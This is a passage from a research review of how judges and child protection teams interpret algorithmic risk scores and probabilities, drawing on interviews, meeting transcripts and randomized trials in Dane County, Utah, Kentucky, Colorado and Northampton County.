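Dane County announced in a memo, Clark-Bernhardt's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (2019), that commissioners would receive the printout in all eligible cases from January 2020, four years before the final summary of the results.

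The same series of trials included Utah, where judges make their first release decision from written files, without a hearing. *Triage Score* (2026) explains that the researchers obtained the files the judges saw, which removes much of the uncertainty about what else influenced them. But the Utah trial, like the one in Dane County, compared decisions made with and without the assessment, so it cannot isolate the effect of the mapping either.

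### When judges cite a score and when they set it aside

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts about how they use risk scores in pretrial hearings, which typically last about five minutes. They were 44% of the judges assigned to these hearings in the four courts. Esthappan also observed one of the courts for 50 hours.

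Judges valued scores most when they were short of time. One said that when he had just rushed into court, he opened the file and went straight to the score. When he had more time, he wanted to know why a score was high before accepting it. Another judge found scores most useful when they were "either really high or really low" and doubted that a middling score helped much.

Judges set scores aside when they thought the tool had missed or exaggerated something. One judge dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 grams of crack cocaine, because it came from a long criminal history. At a hearing that Esthappan observed, the same judge detained a man charged with battery involving a high-capacity firearm magazine. The man's score was low, but the tool did not count the weapon.

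Neither decision necessarily reflects a misunderstanding of the score. An observed rate for everyone with a low score would not show how much a particular weapon adds to the risk, but it could give the judge a starting point. She might decide differently if she knew she was adjusting upwards from 5% rather than 25%.

Judges also used scores to defend decisions they found politically difficult. One admitted citing a score to justify releasing someone whom the victim wanted in jail. Several feared appearing in the news if a defendant they released hurt someone, but faced no similar scrutiny for detaining a person who would have done no harm. When a score did not support their decision, judges in the observed court said they were ruling "despite the" score and gave their own reasons.

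These accounts support Albright's idea that a tool can protect a judge from blame. Esthappan argues that judges use scores selectively to justify punitive decisions, whereas Albright found that Kentucky's recommendations made judges more lenient. Both can be true, because the protection depends on which decision the score or recommendation supports. A judge can also cite a low score to defend a lenient decision to an angry victim.

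The interviews are limited evidence about the mapping because judges described their own behaviour. The four courts also used different tools, and Esthappan analysed the interviews together, so they cannot show whether judges treated a number differently from a label.

### Child protection teams with a probability on the screen

When someone reports that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect, a child protection team decides whether to investigate the family. This decision is a useful parallel to a court's because in both, officials under time pressure have to turn a risk score into a yes or a no. But an investigation does not put anyone in jail, no lawyers argue the case, and the scores described here predict whether the agency will remove the child from home, not whether someone will commit a crime.

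Teams in two Colorado trials had more information about their scale than the commissioners in Dane County did. The teams' screens showed a score from 1 to 20 and the predicted probability that the child would be removed within two years. A team could use this probability as it would an observed rate, though it came from a model.

In one of these tools, a score of 1 meant a probability of less than 0.5%, a 15 meant 14%, and a 20 meant 48% (Grimon and Mills, 2026, *Better Together?*). The scores sorted children into 20 ranked bands, so reading 15 out of 20 as a 75% chance would have overstated the probability by 61 percentage points. The screen showed the correct probability, but teams appear to have discussed only the score.

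The other trial took place in Douglas County. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 team meetings, which covered 207 reports of possible maltreatment. Only some teams had access to the tool, and they looked at the score after discussing each case and reaching a first view.

Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and largely disregarded those in the middle. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. A team unsure about a difficult case saw a score of 8 and found it no help, although an 8 indicated a low probability of removal. Any score below 9 meant less than a 5% chance, compared with 35% for a score of 20.

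The teams could have agreed on a probability above which they would usually investigate, but no transcript shows a team doing so. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that workers may have overlooked the probabilities because the score was more prominent, or found them unhelpful because they differed little in the middle of the scale. The second reason would be sensible, because if an 8 and a 12 carry similar risks, the exact figures give a team little reason to treat the two children differently.

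Putting the mapping on the screen did not ensure that caseworkers used it, and limited training may also have played a part. They had a compulsory three-hour session on the tool, but some admitted they had not read the materials or did not understand what the scores meant.

When the score contradicted their view, caseworkers usually discounted it, saying that it gave too much weight to old records or missed details in the new report. They were often right that it lacked something important, because the tool left out the current allegation. A high score changed the team's decision in only two cases, with scores of 16 and 20, both times towards more intervention. In another discussion, workers worried that a supervisor might overturn their decision not to investigate "because of the score", which resembles the fear of blame in Albright's model.

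Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions to investigate, but their sample was small. Their estimate is compatible with a ten-point higher score either lowering the odds of an investigation or raising them by nearly 80%.

A risk assessment tool can be useful even if people do not follow its scores. Grimon and Mills randomly assigned whether child protection teams had access to a tool when discussing each of 4,681 children. Teams recorded using it in at least 73% of cases when it was available. Access reduced injury-related hospital admissions by 21% and lowered a combined index of harm by 0.05 standard deviations, without changing the overall rate of investigation. The evidence for the combined index is fairly weak (p = 0.046), and the estimates vary with the sample and the measure.

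Teams with the tool investigated more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those in better health, but they did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills think the score summarised the family's history, which left workers free to concentrate on what was new in the report. If so, a study that measured only how closely workers followed the score would have missed the benefit. The trial compared teams that saw both a score and a probability with teams that saw neither, so it cannot show whether the probability contributed.

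*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a third trial, in which supervisors in Northampton County received a risk score alongside the usual records. Across 4,752 referrals, access to the score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. This matches the attention to extreme scores in Douglas County, but in Northampton County the scores changed what officials did. Later reports of maltreatment also fell.

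### Comparing the field with the laboratory

Mid-range scores had little influence in either setting. Krauss's mock jurors treated four risk levels as two, and one of the judges Yacoby and colleagues interviewed accepted recommendations more readily at the ends of the scale than in the middle. This is partly reasonable, because an extreme score is stronger evidence for one action. But a mid-range score can be decisive for a judge whose threshold is in the middle of the scale, and a mid-range rank, like the 8 in Douglas County, can correspond to a low probability.

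Most laboratory experiments that changed how they presented a risk found no effect on decisions, while in Kentucky a label of "moderate" rather than "low" made a difference of about ten percentage points. Sample size could explain much of this discrepancy, because the experiments by Aelick, Zottola and Rodriguez were all too small to reliably detect an effect as large as Kentucky's.

The effect of labels may also depend on what other information people have. Kentucky judges heard a short summary by telephone, with no defendant or lawyer present, so the label made up a large part of what they knew. Participants in vignette studies could reread the facts. If labels matter most when people know little else, disclosing how scores map to labels should have its largest effect in the fastest hearings, although these also leave the least time to explain the mapping.

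The contrast was reversed for probabilities. Batastini's jurors gave lower estimates when an expert told them the rate of new violence, while the Colorado teams saw a probability but did not discuss it. The jurors had to answer with a percentage, so the rate was directly useful. The teams had to decide whether to investigate, and nobody had told them what probability was high enough to do so. An agency that wants its staff to use observed rates may also have to discuss decision thresholds with them.

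The crowdworkers and the agency teams also differed when they answered before seeing the tool's output. Fogliato's crowdworkers then moved their answers closer to the tool's, whereas Douglas County's teams rarely changed theirs. The teams had to agree on a decision and defend it to colleagues, which may have made it harder to reverse. They also had information that the tool lacked, while the crowdworkers' tool used every fact they could see. Relying less on the tool may therefore have been a mistake for the crowdworkers but good judgement for the teams.

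Experience is another possible reason. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers at a child abuse hotline made decisions closer to the scores than did senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. Experience was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the workers could be responsible. But if experience is the cause, crowdworkers with no background in the field should follow a score more readily than judges, and newly appointed judges might respond more to an explanation of the score than colleagues who set bail for years without scores.
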